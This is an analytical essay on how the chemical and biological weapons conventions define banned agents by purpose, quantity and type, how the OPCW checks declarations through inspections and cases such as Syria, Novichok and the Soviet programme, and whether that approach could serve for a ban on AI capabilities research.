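# The general purpose criterion of the chemical and biological weapons conventions as a template for bans on AI research

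## What the two conventions prohibit and how purpose enters the definition

The general purpose criterion is a rule for drafting weapons bans. It is central to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which outlaws germ and toxin weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which outlaws poison gas and related weapons. The negotiators of both treaties had to deal with substances that are dangerous but also useful. Chlorine, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War, but chemical plants use it by the tonne. Under the criterion, an agent is a prohibited weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A factory may therefore keep chlorine for industrial use, but stockpiling it for gas shells is prohibited.

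A substance, method or finding is usually called "dual use" if it can serve both permitted and prohibited ends. Much research on artificial intelligence (AI) is dual use, since work that makes an AI system safer may also make it more powerful. A ban on AI research might therefore borrow the general purpose criterion to permit the safety work and forbid the rest. How much it could borrow depends on what the criterion does in the two conventions.

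### The wording

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention commits parties "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". The same ban covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The article does not list diseases. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*, an introductory note for the United Nations' legal library, calls the article's test a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion and points out that the whole treaty is barely half as long as a single article of the chemical convention.

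The negotiators explained two of the adjectives in the biological convention. According to Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, "prophylactic" covers diagnosis, therapy and immunisation, while "protective" covers masks, protective clothing, air and water filters, detectors and decontamination equipment. "Protective" does not cover keeping germs for defence, retaliation or deterrence. The phrase "other peaceful purposes" remains unclear, though Goldblat assumes that it includes scientific experiments.

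Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a longer and more careful definition. Paragraph 1(a) classes all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention ...". Paragraph 2 defines a toxic chemical very broadly, as any chemical that, by acting chemically on the processes of life, "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals". The definition lists shells and other devices for releasing the chemicals separately, so a drum of nerve agent is a weapon even without a shell.

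Paragraph 9 sets out the "purposes not prohibited" under four headings:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on using toxicity as a method of warfare (a toxic rocket fuel, say, which an army wants for its energy);
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

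### Three working parts

The criterion prohibits every toxic chemical by default and exempts those held for a permitted purpose. On a plain reading, an accuser therefore does not have to show that the holder planned to use a chemical in war. A stock of toxic chemical counts as a weapon if nobody can name a permitted use for it. The words "no justification" in the biological treaty have much the same effect, because they leave the holder to justify the stock.

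A permitted purpose is easy to claim under either treaty. The chemical treaty limits permitted purposes to four headings, but the first ends with "or other peaceful purposes", which leaves room for almost any civil activity. The biological treaty describes permitted purposes only as "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful".

The remaining part, the types-and-quantities test, means that a claimed purpose can be checked against facts. Goldblat writes that "hostile intentions, like any other intentions, cannot be verified", but a substance can be identified and weighed. If a laboratory says it keeps a nerve agent for testing gas masks, a few grams would fit that purpose, but several tonnes would not. The type of substance matters too. A pesticide maker has uses for many poisons, but it would need some other explanation for holding one that no pesticide process involves.

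All this presumes that somebody knows what materials a given purpose requires, and how much of each. For biological agents, Goldblat found no agreed standards for the quantities that different states might need, and no duty on the parties to declare what they hold. Material accountancy, the bookkeeping of stocks that serves some other arms control agreements, is not practicable for germs and toxins. He concluded that the requirement to justify a stock "does not carry sufficient weight". Half a century after the negotiators wrote "quantities" into Article I, specialists are still proposing ways to give the word a number. *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, suggests that a scientific body under the convention could set benchmarks for such things as a justified quantity of stored samples. It praises the biological definition as "future-proof" and names the difficulty of proving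 malicious intent as part of the treaty's critical weakness. The chemical treaty deals with quantities better because it has declarations, inspectors and some specific figures.

### Whose purpose, and what if there are two

The words "where intended" in the chemical treaty do not specify whose intention counts. The duties in both treaties fall on states, so a government's own purposes count first. A company's purposes also count, but the company answers for them to its own government. Article VI, paragraph 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each state to ensure that people develop, produce, keep, transfer or use toxic chemicals anywhere under its jurisdiction "only" for purposes not prohibited. Perry Robinson (1998), in *The CWC Verification Regime*, concludes that national authorities, not the international inspectorate, are responsible for upholding the criterion for the many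 chemicals that are on none of the treaty's lists. He recognized that a government that is itself cheating would be unreliable in this role, citing Iraq and the Soviet Union, and proposed closer links between national and international bodies.

States have also disagreed about who decides which items are banned. When Switzerland ratified the biological treaty, it reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment and means of delivery fell under the definition. The United States objected that no state should decide this alone. In the American view, the ban covered items whose design showed that they could have no use other than the prohibited one, or that they were intended to be capable of it. Goldblat, who reports the exchange, adds that few weapons or pieces of equipment would meet those criteria.

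The treaties apply to individuals mainly through national law. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to pass criminal laws covering acts on its territory and acts by its nationals anywhere. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Crawford, Dugard, Heymann and colleagues, 1998) would make work on these weapons an international crime, so it has to define the mental state required for guilt. It requires that the person acted "knowingly", and it allows the defence that he or she "reasonably believed" the conduct was not prohibited. A junior chemist who made an honest and reasonable mistake about the project would therefore have a defence, but following a superior's orders would not be one.

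Mixed purposes are harder to judge because neither definition has a rule for a holder with two purposes at once. The word "only" in Article VI of the chemical treaty suggests that a hostile purpose makes a stock illegal even if the stock also has a genuine peaceful purpose. Read literally, the biological treaty is more lenient. If a vaccine programme needs a certain amount of anthrax, that amount is justified whatever else the government hopes to do with it. A British draft of 1969, reproduced in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), would have been stricter. It banned agents with "no independent peaceful justification". The 1972 treaty does not include the word "independent", which presumably meant that the peaceful reason had to be sufficient without the military one.

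The quantity test can distinguish a permitted purpose from a prohibited one when they require different amounts of a chemical. If a plant needs ten tonnes and holds fifty, its operator has to explain the other forty. The test can't distinguish the purposes when the same experiment, with the same amount of material, serves both.

### Why the negotiators settled on purpose

The idea of defining banned weapons by their purpose took almost fifty years to get from a failed trade clause into a treaty in force. In May 1925 a League of Nations conference on the arms trade opened in Geneva, and the American delegate, Senator Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting poison gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". This wording already defined the banned gases by their purpose, but the proposal ran into difficulty within weeks. According to Arms Control Law's *The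 Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), a technical committee consulted chemists, physiologists and bacteriologists and learned that peacetime industry used all the materials of chemical warfare every day. Professor Mayer of the Collège de France saw "very little difference" between making pharmaceuticals and making the injurious substances of war. Professor Zanetti of Columbia University warned that chemical factories could switch to war production "almost overnight".

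The committee gave up on the trade ban because it would have been unworkable for most chemicals and useless against any power with a large chemical industry. The committee's rapporteur, the Italian general de Marinis, added that the ban would leave countries without such an industry dangerously inferior to those with one. The delegates instead banned the use of the weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925, but did not prohibit their production or stockpiling.

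The 1925 Geneva Protocol gave a purpose test the prohibited purpose it needs. As The Trench, a website on the history of chemical and biological disarmament, explains, no general treaty outlawed gas warfare before 1925, so diplomats had no legal basis for telling legitimate uses of toxic chemicals from prohibited ones. Even a shipment "for war" had no illegal purpose. Once the Protocol had banned gas warfare, experts could begin to separate the means of waging it from legitimate uses of chemicals. League committees took up this work, and slides published by The Trench (2015) trace the foundations of the criterion to a Special Commission report of May 1932. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a chapter in a history of the biological convention, likewise traces the definitions in both modern treaties to the League's technical committees. However, the disarmament conference of the 1930s failed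 and formally closed in 1937.

Britain tabled its draft for a separate biological treaty on 10 July 1969. On 5 August 1971 the United States and a Soviet-led group of states introduced identical texts, and the UN General Assembly approved the resulting treaty that December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. As Perry Robinson says, the negotiators of the chemical treaty then copied the criterion from the biological treaty to give their own text adequate scope. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and has been in force since 29 April 1997.

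Perry Robinson gives two reasons why a list of banned agents would have been inadequate, though simpler to write and police. First, some potential weapons have lawful uses. Chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide were among the first military gases, and industry uses all three in bulk to make other products. Pharmaceutical firms have uses for botulinum toxins and for saxitoxin, a poison under the treaty's strictest controls. A list would have had to either ban these substances, which would have stopped lawful work, or omit them, which would have let armies stockpile them. Second, nobody drafting a list could account for agents that a state has invented and kept secret, agents not yet discovered, or known poisons that a new manufacturing method suddenly makes cheap. The Harvard Sussex Program's *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*, a guide to the proposed criminal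 treaty, credits the general purpose criterion with the same two advantages.

### Research is not among the banned acts

Both conventions forbid states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring the weapons. The chemical treaty also forbids military preparations to use them. Neither treaty includes research among the forbidden acts, and the chemical treaty lists it as a permitted purpose.

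Goldblat suggests that the biological negotiators left research out of the ban because civil research is hard to tell from military research, and defensive military projects are hard to tell from offensive ones. Nicholas Sims, a scholar of international relations quoted in the *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*, saw a familiar pattern in arms control, where negotiators ban development but not research because of the limits of verification. He doubted that the split made technological sense and said that it called for a "suspension of disbelief". In their handbook on the chemical treaty, Walter Krutzsch and Ralf Trapp try to make the distinction usable. They take "develop" to mean preparing the production of weapons, and say it can be recognised by the equipment and methods in a particular laboratory. This is sensible advice, but it does not answer Goldblat's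 objection that a country can develop warfare agents inside a research facility.

The British draft of 1969 would have banned research on the basis of its purpose. Article II obliged states not to conduct, assist or permit "research aimed at production" of prohibited agents. The draft did not provide for inspectors. Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty* records the minister George Thomson telling a questioner that inspection of biological installations would have to be "so intrusive as to be politically unacceptable to many states". The draft did not mention development, which the 1972 treaty names instead of research.

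A research ban would therefore require more of the criterion than either convention does in its final form. Both conventions use it to classify objects, such as chemicals, by their purpose. The chemical convention lists research among the permitted purposes for a toxic chemical. A research ban would have to classify the research itself, which cannot be measured in tonnes. The number of scientists, the budget or the type of equipment might substitute for quantity, but two projects with opposite aims can match on all three.

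### Four ways to draft a ban

Purpose is one of several criteria a drafter can use to define a prohibition, and the Chemical Weapons Convention contains an example of each. Some of these provisions define or control chemicals without banning them outright, but they show how a ban of each kind would work.

| Method | Example from the chemical treaty | What an official has to find out | Where it goes wrong |
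|---|---|---|---|
| By list | Three Schedules name the chemicals subject to declaration and routine inspection | Which chemical it is | A new or secret agent is on no list |
| By quantity threshold | A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total | How much there is | A violator stays just below the limit |
| By expected effect | A "toxic chemical" is anything that can kill, incapacitate or do permanent harm through its action on life processes | What the chemical can do | Industrial chlorine falls under the rule along with nerve gas |
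| By purpose | A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose | Why the holder has it | A false claim can look just like a true one |

The rules further down the table are less likely to become outdated, but they are harder for an official to apply. A list of chemicals is easy to apply because a chemist can identify a sample in an afternoon. However, National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Fundamental Provisions*, an Indian government guide, lists toxicity, past use in chemical warfare and commercial utility as the criteria for choosing the scheduled chemicals, and the past-use criterion can't identify a weapon nobody has used. The Harvard Sussex drafters refused to put a minimum scale in their list of crimes because such a threshold would create a "safe harbor" for anyone who deliberately kept production under it.

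An effect-based definition covers an activity based on its expected result, whatever its purpose. It works well for new kinds of activity and treats a sincere scientist and a liar alike. But because it ignores purpose, it cannot by itself exempt medical or industrial work. A purpose-based definition can, but applying it requires judging claims about people's intentions.

The chemical treaty uses all four approaches. It defines toxic chemicals by their effects, then exempts most industrial activity through its list of permitted purposes. The quantities of a chemical provide a check on whether its claimed purpose is true, and the Schedules set priorities for inspection. The purpose clause depends most on the other parts, so a ban in another field that copied only that clause would lack the support it needs.

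### The question for AI research

Alignment research is research meant to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research is research that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. A drafter who wanted to stop capabilities research but let alignment research continue could follow the chemical treaty closely by forbidding AI research by default, naming alignment as a permitted purpose, and testing every claim to that purpose against facts about the project. But alignment research is defined by its aim and capabilities research by its result, so a single experiment can be both. Can a purpose clause deal with that overlap? And is there anything about an AI project that an outsider could count or inspect to check its stated purpose, as an inspector weighs a stock of chemicals?

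## How the Chemical Weapons Convention checks purpose in industry and laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the job of checking purposes between national governments and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague with 193 member states. OPCW inspectors start with a form on which a government has stated what its factories and laboratories make, how much and, in some cases, why. They then compare the form with tanks, logbooks and samples.

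### Declarations, schedules and thresholds

Each state must first pass a law that binds its companies and laboratories to the permitted purposes. It must also set up a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and usually collects the figures. India's law, which the legal database Indian Kanoon reproduces, copies the opening of the treaty's list of permitted purposes word for word. Britain's office is part of the energy ministry, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and reports to Parliament each year on its declarations, inspections and licences, as in the *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

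No government could collect figures from everyone who uses a poisonous chemical, because that would include every swimming pool operator. The treaty's three Schedules narrow the task by ranking chemicals by their danger and their ordinary uses. Inspection guidance from the UK government (2016) describes Schedule 1 chemicals as weapons with little or no other use, and Schedule 2 chemicals as toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use. Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry may make "in large commercial quantities", according to the treaty's criteria as quoted in an OPCW (2019) guide. Many plants that make only unscheduled organic chemicals must also be declared, because a plant that can make many products could switch to a dangerous one.

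The thresholds below are yearly amounts from the treaty's Verification Annex, the part that lays down how inspections work.

| Category | Examples | A site must declare above | Routine inspection is possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g for civil research; any amount for protective work | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol (an ink solvent and an ingredient of mustard gas) | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
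| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Dyes, pesticides, drug ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A plastics manufacturer that makes 50 tonnes of phosgene a year has to declare it, but that output alone won't trigger a routine inspection. The thresholds therefore rest on the assumption, which nobody checks case by case, that a modest amount of a common industrial chemical is probably meant for industrial use.

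A routine inspection opens with a briefing by the plant's staff. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, this should take no more than three hours and cover the plant's main activities, equipment and safety rules. The inspectors may then tour the site, ask questions and read the records. At a Schedule 2 plant they check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals, that output and consumption match the declaration, and that no Schedule 2 material has gone to a prohibited use. At a Schedule 3 plant, or one that makes only unscheduled chemicals, they normally have one day and aim in particular to confirm that there is no Schedule 1 production. They don't have to establish how the plant's Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, will be used.

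The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 11 were at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 plants, 10 at Schedule 3 plants, and 130 at plants in the unscheduled category. It plans 210 for 2026, though the Director-General warned that travel costs and security restrictions might prevent it from completing them all.

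Trade figures provide a check that doesn't require a visit. States report their imports and exports of scheduled chemicals, and the figures for each sale should match. If the exporting country declares 12 tonnes and the importing country declares 7, someone has to explain the difference.

### The limits on Schedule 1 chemicals

For the classic warfare agents the rules on purpose are much tighter. Part VI of the Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces, allows a state to make, hold or use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Industry, agriculture and "other peaceful purposes", which the treaty's general definition accepts, can't justify a gram of sarin. Even for the four remaining purposes, the types and quantities must be "strictly limited to those which can be justified".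 The annex then adds fixed numbers:

- A state may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in any year.
- Production normally takes place at one "single small-scale facility" that the state has approved. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may total no more than 500 litres. The production lines may not be set up to run continuously.
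- One other approved facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes.
- Further approved facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.
- A laboratory may make less than 100 g a year for those same civil purposes without any declaration or international inspection. Protective work does not qualify for this exemption.

The vessel rule limits production capacity, so it is useful whatever the facility's director intends. A state that secretly wanted an arsenal would need a long time to produce one in small vessels.

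Declared facilities must report purposes as well as amounts. Each year they state how much of each chemical they consumed and for what, and they give the recipient and purpose of every shipment. They also forecast the next year's production and its purpose. A state must notify the OPCW 30 days before it sends a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, and the recipient may not pass it to a third country. An exception based on substance, amount and purpose allows a state to give notice as late as the time of transfer when it ships up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical diagnosis.

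At the single small-scale facility, which has the highest permitted output, the inspectors' stated aim is to verify that the declared quantities are correct and that the total stays within one tonne. At the 10 kg facilities, they must also verify that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose" and that nobody has diverted the chemical.

### Nerve agent for an antidote trial

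Suppose a laboratory makes sarin to test an antidote on guinea pigs. If each animal receives 0.1 mg and the trial uses 1,000 animals a year (illustrative figures), the animals need 0.1 g a year. Chemists also need some sarin for purity checks, some will decay in storage and some batches will fail, so a cautious director might ask for ten times as much, or 1 g.

If the laboratory made 3 g, an inspector would probably not object. If it made 20 g, the director would have to name another experiment that needed the extra. A stock of 100 g would be enough to dose a million guinea pigs, 10 kg a hundred million, and one tonne, the whole national allowance, ten billion.

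On these assumptions, the claim that the sarin is for testing antidotes stops being credible somewhere between a few grams and a few tens of grams. The fixed limits are far higher because they cap every programme, whatever it needs. An inspector has to estimate what a particular programme needs from the trial's protocol, which gives the number of animals, the dose and the number of repeats. To judge whether the stock is too large, the inspector therefore needs to be able to read a protocol and know how much sarin normally spoils.

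The exemption also depends on the purpose of the work, which is the hardest thing to check. If the laboratory calls the work medical research, it can make 60 g a year without telling the OPCW, which will not ask why it made 60 g for a trial that needed 1 g. If the work counts as protective because the antidote is for soldiers, the same 60 g must come from an approved and declared facility. An antidote to a nerve agent could reasonably fall into either category.

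At a declared facility, inspectors can at least calculate a material balance, which compares the amount of a chemical that should be in the store with the amount they find. If the facility starts the year with 200 g, makes 900 g and records that its staff used 700 g in tests, 400 g should remain. If the inspectors find 250 g, the operator has to explain the missing 150 g.

The stock figures can also balance when they are false. If the tests used 300 g and somebody took 400 g, an entry of "700 g consumed" would account for the full amount. To detect this, the inspectors would need evidence from outside the stock ledger, such as how many animals the laboratory bought or how many gas masks it tested.

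### Inspections on suspicion

Routine visits go only to sites that a state has declared, but any party may also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site on another party's territory, declared or not. The other party may not refuse. It may protect unrelated secrets, for instance by covering equipment or limiting inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random, but it must then try to satisfy them in some other way. NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* notes that the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states, can stop a request only by a three-quarters majority.

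No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. None had by 2021, and the Director-General's March 2026 account of the organisation's work, which describes its inspections and investigations in some detail, mentions none. Accusations have been common, however. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discusses what would have been the first, and its subtitle calls the procedure "uncharted territory". An accuser presumably worries that a search will find nothing and so clear the suspect, or that the request will expose an intelligence source.

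Under the convention, the OPCW's staff cannot open an investigation unless a state requests one, as the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reminded members. After allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, the Director-General said in March 2026 that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request and had no authority to act on his own initiative.

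Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare five security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and conclude that inspection and monitoring powers have been vital to the OPCW. That is easy to accept for routine inspections, which the OPCW conducts by the hundred. The value of challenge inspections is harder to judge, because no government has ever requested one. Fear of a challenge inspection may have kept some government from cheating, but a government could also have noticed that they are never requested and discounted the threat.

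### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine is not listed on any Schedule. It contains no carbon, so it also falls outside the category of unscheduled organic chemicals. A chlorine plant therefore needs no declaration, however much it makes. The prohibition still applies to any chlorine that someone intends to use as a weapon.

Syria's air force dropped cylinders of chlorine from helicopters during the civil war. On the evening of 7 April 2018, one cylinder landed on the balcony of a residential building in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Greengarden reports about 43 dead and more than 500 injured. In 2019, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine, and in January 2023 they attributed the attack to the Syrian air force. Syria's government and Russia rejected the findings.

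In 2020, the OPCW's own staff for the first time formally accused a party to the treaty of using chemical weapons. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes how the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team found Syrian government forces responsible for several attacks in late March 2017. Two involved sarin, and in another a chlorine cylinder hit a hospital.

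The team's latest report, from January 2026, concerns Kafr Zeita, where an earlier OPCW mission had examined an industrial chlorine cylinder. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a military helicopter dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder onto a system of caves there between 19:00 and 19:40 on 1 October 2016. The attack injured 35 people. The investigators identified the type of helicopter and the force that controlled it.

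The investigators could infer purpose from how the chlorine was used, without finding out what a commander was thinking. Chlorine has peaceful uses, such as treating water, but none of them involves dropping a cylinder from a helicopter onto a cave where people are sheltering. This evidence was strong, but it was available only after the attack, and in the case of Kafr Zeita the finding came more than nine years later.

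Purpose is harder to judge when a cylinder has not been dropped. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the fallen Assad government told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW thought the cylinders might count as chemical weapons. The evidence of a hostile purpose was their location and what insiders said about them. The OPCW asked the new Syrian authorities to keep the cylinders in place, but they were gone when its team arrived on 27 January 2026, so the team could not examine them there. Syrian officials said the next day that the cylinders had reportedly ended up in a local scrapyard a month earlier. At the scrapyard, the team found parts that may have come from them.

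### Novichok and epibatidine

Chlorine is missing from the Schedules because the world uses so much of it. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed late in the Cold War, were also missing, although they had no comparable civilian use. In March 2018 one of them poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury, and that summer it killed Dawn Sturgess, a local woman. The British government blames Russian operatives, which Russia denies. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* repeated the accusation in November 2026.

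British police found the highest concentration of the nerve agent on the Skripals' front door. At Britain's request, the OPCW had its designated laboratories test samples. They confirmed the British identification of the chemical and noted its high purity, but the OPCW did not say who had made it. The agent's placement on a family's front door was enough to rule out a permitted purpose, such as testing gas masks or antidotes.

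The agent was on no Schedule at the time, but it was already illegal as a weapon under the treaty's general definition. On 27 November 2019, the parties adopted two decisions that added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, including the Novichok agents. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), this was the first amendment of the lists since the treaty came into force in 1997. The criteria for listing chemicals had long allowed such additions. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annexure on Chemicals* lists as one criterion a structure closely related to that of a chemical already in Schedule 1.

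The changes in 2020 were administrative. Schedule 1's declaration rules, one-tonne ceiling and facility limits now applied to the new entries (OPCW, 2020). This was useful because a defence laboratory that made a little Novichok to test its detectors now had to do so at a declared site, where inspectors could compare the amount with the tests.

By July 2025 the additions had taken effect in the national law of 82 of the 193 parties, and 12 more had begun the process, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The other 99 either had not acted or had not informed the OPCW.

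Murdering one person takes far less nerve agent than the 100 g that a civil laboratory may make each year without declaring it, so checking quantities would not have caught a poisoner under either the old lists or the new ones. The types-and-quantities test suits military programmes because armies need tonnes.

In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden told the OPCW's Director-General that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from another unscheduled poison, epibatidine, a toxin that occurs in a South American frog, citing analyses of samples from his body. The Director-General replied that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill or harm people, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory.

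His description of epibatidine also shows how a claimed purpose can become less plausible as pharmacology advances. Chemists began synthesising it in the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, but gave up because the gap between a useful dose and a fatal one was too small. A laboratory that made epibatidine in 1995 had a believable medical reason, but one that made the same amount today would have to explain what it hoped to find that earlier chemists had missed.

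### How far the figures reveal a purpose

In routine inspections, the OPCW mostly verifies quantities, facilities and material balances, and infers purpose from them. The inference is often a good one because an arsenal, unlike a research programme, needs large vessels, tonnes of ingredients and somewhere to store the product. A state that keeps to the declared limits on Schedule 1 chemicals will struggle to build an arsenal even if it wants one.

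The description leaves out that under Part VI, inspectors at the 10 kg facilities must compare amounts with the needs of a stated purpose, which requires scientific judgement as well as measurement. It also leaves out that investigations of alleged attacks, as in Syria, rely much more on flight paths, targets and witnesses than on stocks.

More seriously, the inference works only on what a state has declared. Syria is a counterexample to the OPCW's claim, in a text for the United Nations, that its verification ensures that scheduled chemicals are used only for permitted purposes. After Syria joined the treaty in 2013, it left sites, materials and munitions out of its declaration. To their credit, the OPCW's staff noticed that something was wrong and raised 26 issues about the Syrian declarations from 2014 onwards. But by March 2026 only 7 had been resolved, and the remaining 19 involved large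 quantities of possibly undeclared agents and munitions. More than 100 locations may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme.

For more than a decade, inspectors could tell that Syria's declaration was wrong but could not determine the true figures. The missing weapons began to turn up only after Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities let the inspectors in. OPCW teams found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons in May 2026 and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026), an Arabic newspaper report. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) reports that the new authorities amended the original declaration on 15 June 2026 to add what Assad's officials had omitted.

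In October 2026, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* urged the parties to strengthen and update verification, including at the treaty's next review conference in 2028.

### National law and the chemicals on no list

A defender of the convention can reply, as Perry Robinson does, that national authorities are responsible for the unlisted chemicals. Police can investigate a suspicious purchase of chlorine, a licensing office can ask a dealer about the customers, and a court can weigh evidence of intent. All three are better placed to judge purpose than an inspector from The Hague with one day on site. This is a good answer for countries that have the necessary laws and use them.

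According to the OPCW's overview, 166 of the 193 parties had laws implementing the convention at 31 July 2025. In 130 of them, the law covered all of the OPCW's "initial measures", the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons or declarable plants. These measures include definitions, prohibitions, penalties and a National Authority. The other 36 covered only part of them. The remaining 27 parties had passed no such law or had not told the OPCW of one, though 25 of these had a draft.

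The general purpose criterion, and so the whole prohibition, depends on the term "purposes not prohibited". According to the same overview, national measures in 139 states fully define the term, up from 96 in 2013, and those in 6 more define it in part. The other 48 parties, a quarter of the membership, have no reported definition. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because in some countries a treaty's definitions apply automatically in domestic law.

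The states supply these figures themselves. In 2025, 136 of them replied to the OPCW, which generally carried forward the previous entries for the rest. Only 9 of the 27 states without legislation replied. Some governments admitted that they lacked complete information about their own laws on the subject.

The figures also provide little information about how countries control unlisted chemicals in practice. The overview quotes the treaty's duty to restrict all toxic chemicals to permitted purposes, but the control regime it measures consists of reporting on transfers of scheduled chemicals. It also counts bans and penalties written into law, but not prosecutions or the countries where an official has ever questioned a sale of chlorine.

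## Biological research for defence: the Soviet programme and the American threat studies

The Biological Weapons Convention has 190 parties, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary *Biological weapons and health security threats*, but no inspectors. If a government says it grows anthrax to test vaccines, nobody visits the laboratory to check what is in its freezers. Other governments have to judge the claim from satellite photographs, scientific papers, intercepted messages and, occasionally, defectors' accounts.

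The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme on record while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, and falsely said that its laboratories did medical and defensive work. In the late 1990s the United States secretly copied parts of a biological arsenal and also said that the work was defensive, which was probably true. Yet some of the physical evidence looked much the same in both cases.

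### A weapons programme with a civilian front

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official texts. In the early 1970s, soon after signing, it founded Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation for vaccines, antibiotics and other biological products. PBS Frontline describes Biopreparat as the civilian part of the Soviet weapons programme. The armed forces had their own laboratories, including Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg.

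Biopreparat's cover was hard to see through because the organisation did make medicines. Its former first deputy chief, Kanatjan Alibekov, moved to the United States in 1992 and became known there as Ken Alibek. He later estimated that it had roughly 30,000 people at some 40 sites. Much of what outsiders believe about the programme's size comes from him, and a defector has reasons to make his knowledge sound important, but other estimates of the whole programme also run to tens of thousands of staff.

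Alibekov had earlier directed a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. It had ten 20,000-litre fermenters, the tanks in which bacteria grow. By his account, it could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime run of some months. Most of this capacity stood idle in peacetime. The types-and-quantities test is hard to apply to such a plant, because it holds very little agent until it is ordered to start production. The chemical treaty limits the size of reaction vessels for its most dangerous substances, but the biological treaty has no such rule.

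Living agents add a further difficulty because, unlike sarin, they multiply. If a bacterial culture doubles every hour (an illustrative rate), one milligram becomes about a kilogram after 20 hours and about a tonne after 30, given enough tanks and nutrient broth. A vaccine laboratory would normally have a few vials of anthrax in a freezer, which is also enough starting stock for a weapons plant. The plant also needs large tanks and tonnes of broth, but drug and pesticide makers buy those too.

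### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

Anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths by mid-May, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a 2026 review. Witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths, and one article claimed as many as a thousand. The abstract of Guillemin's *Anthrax* (1999), a book about the investigation, gives 64 deaths. The true number probably cannot be established, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

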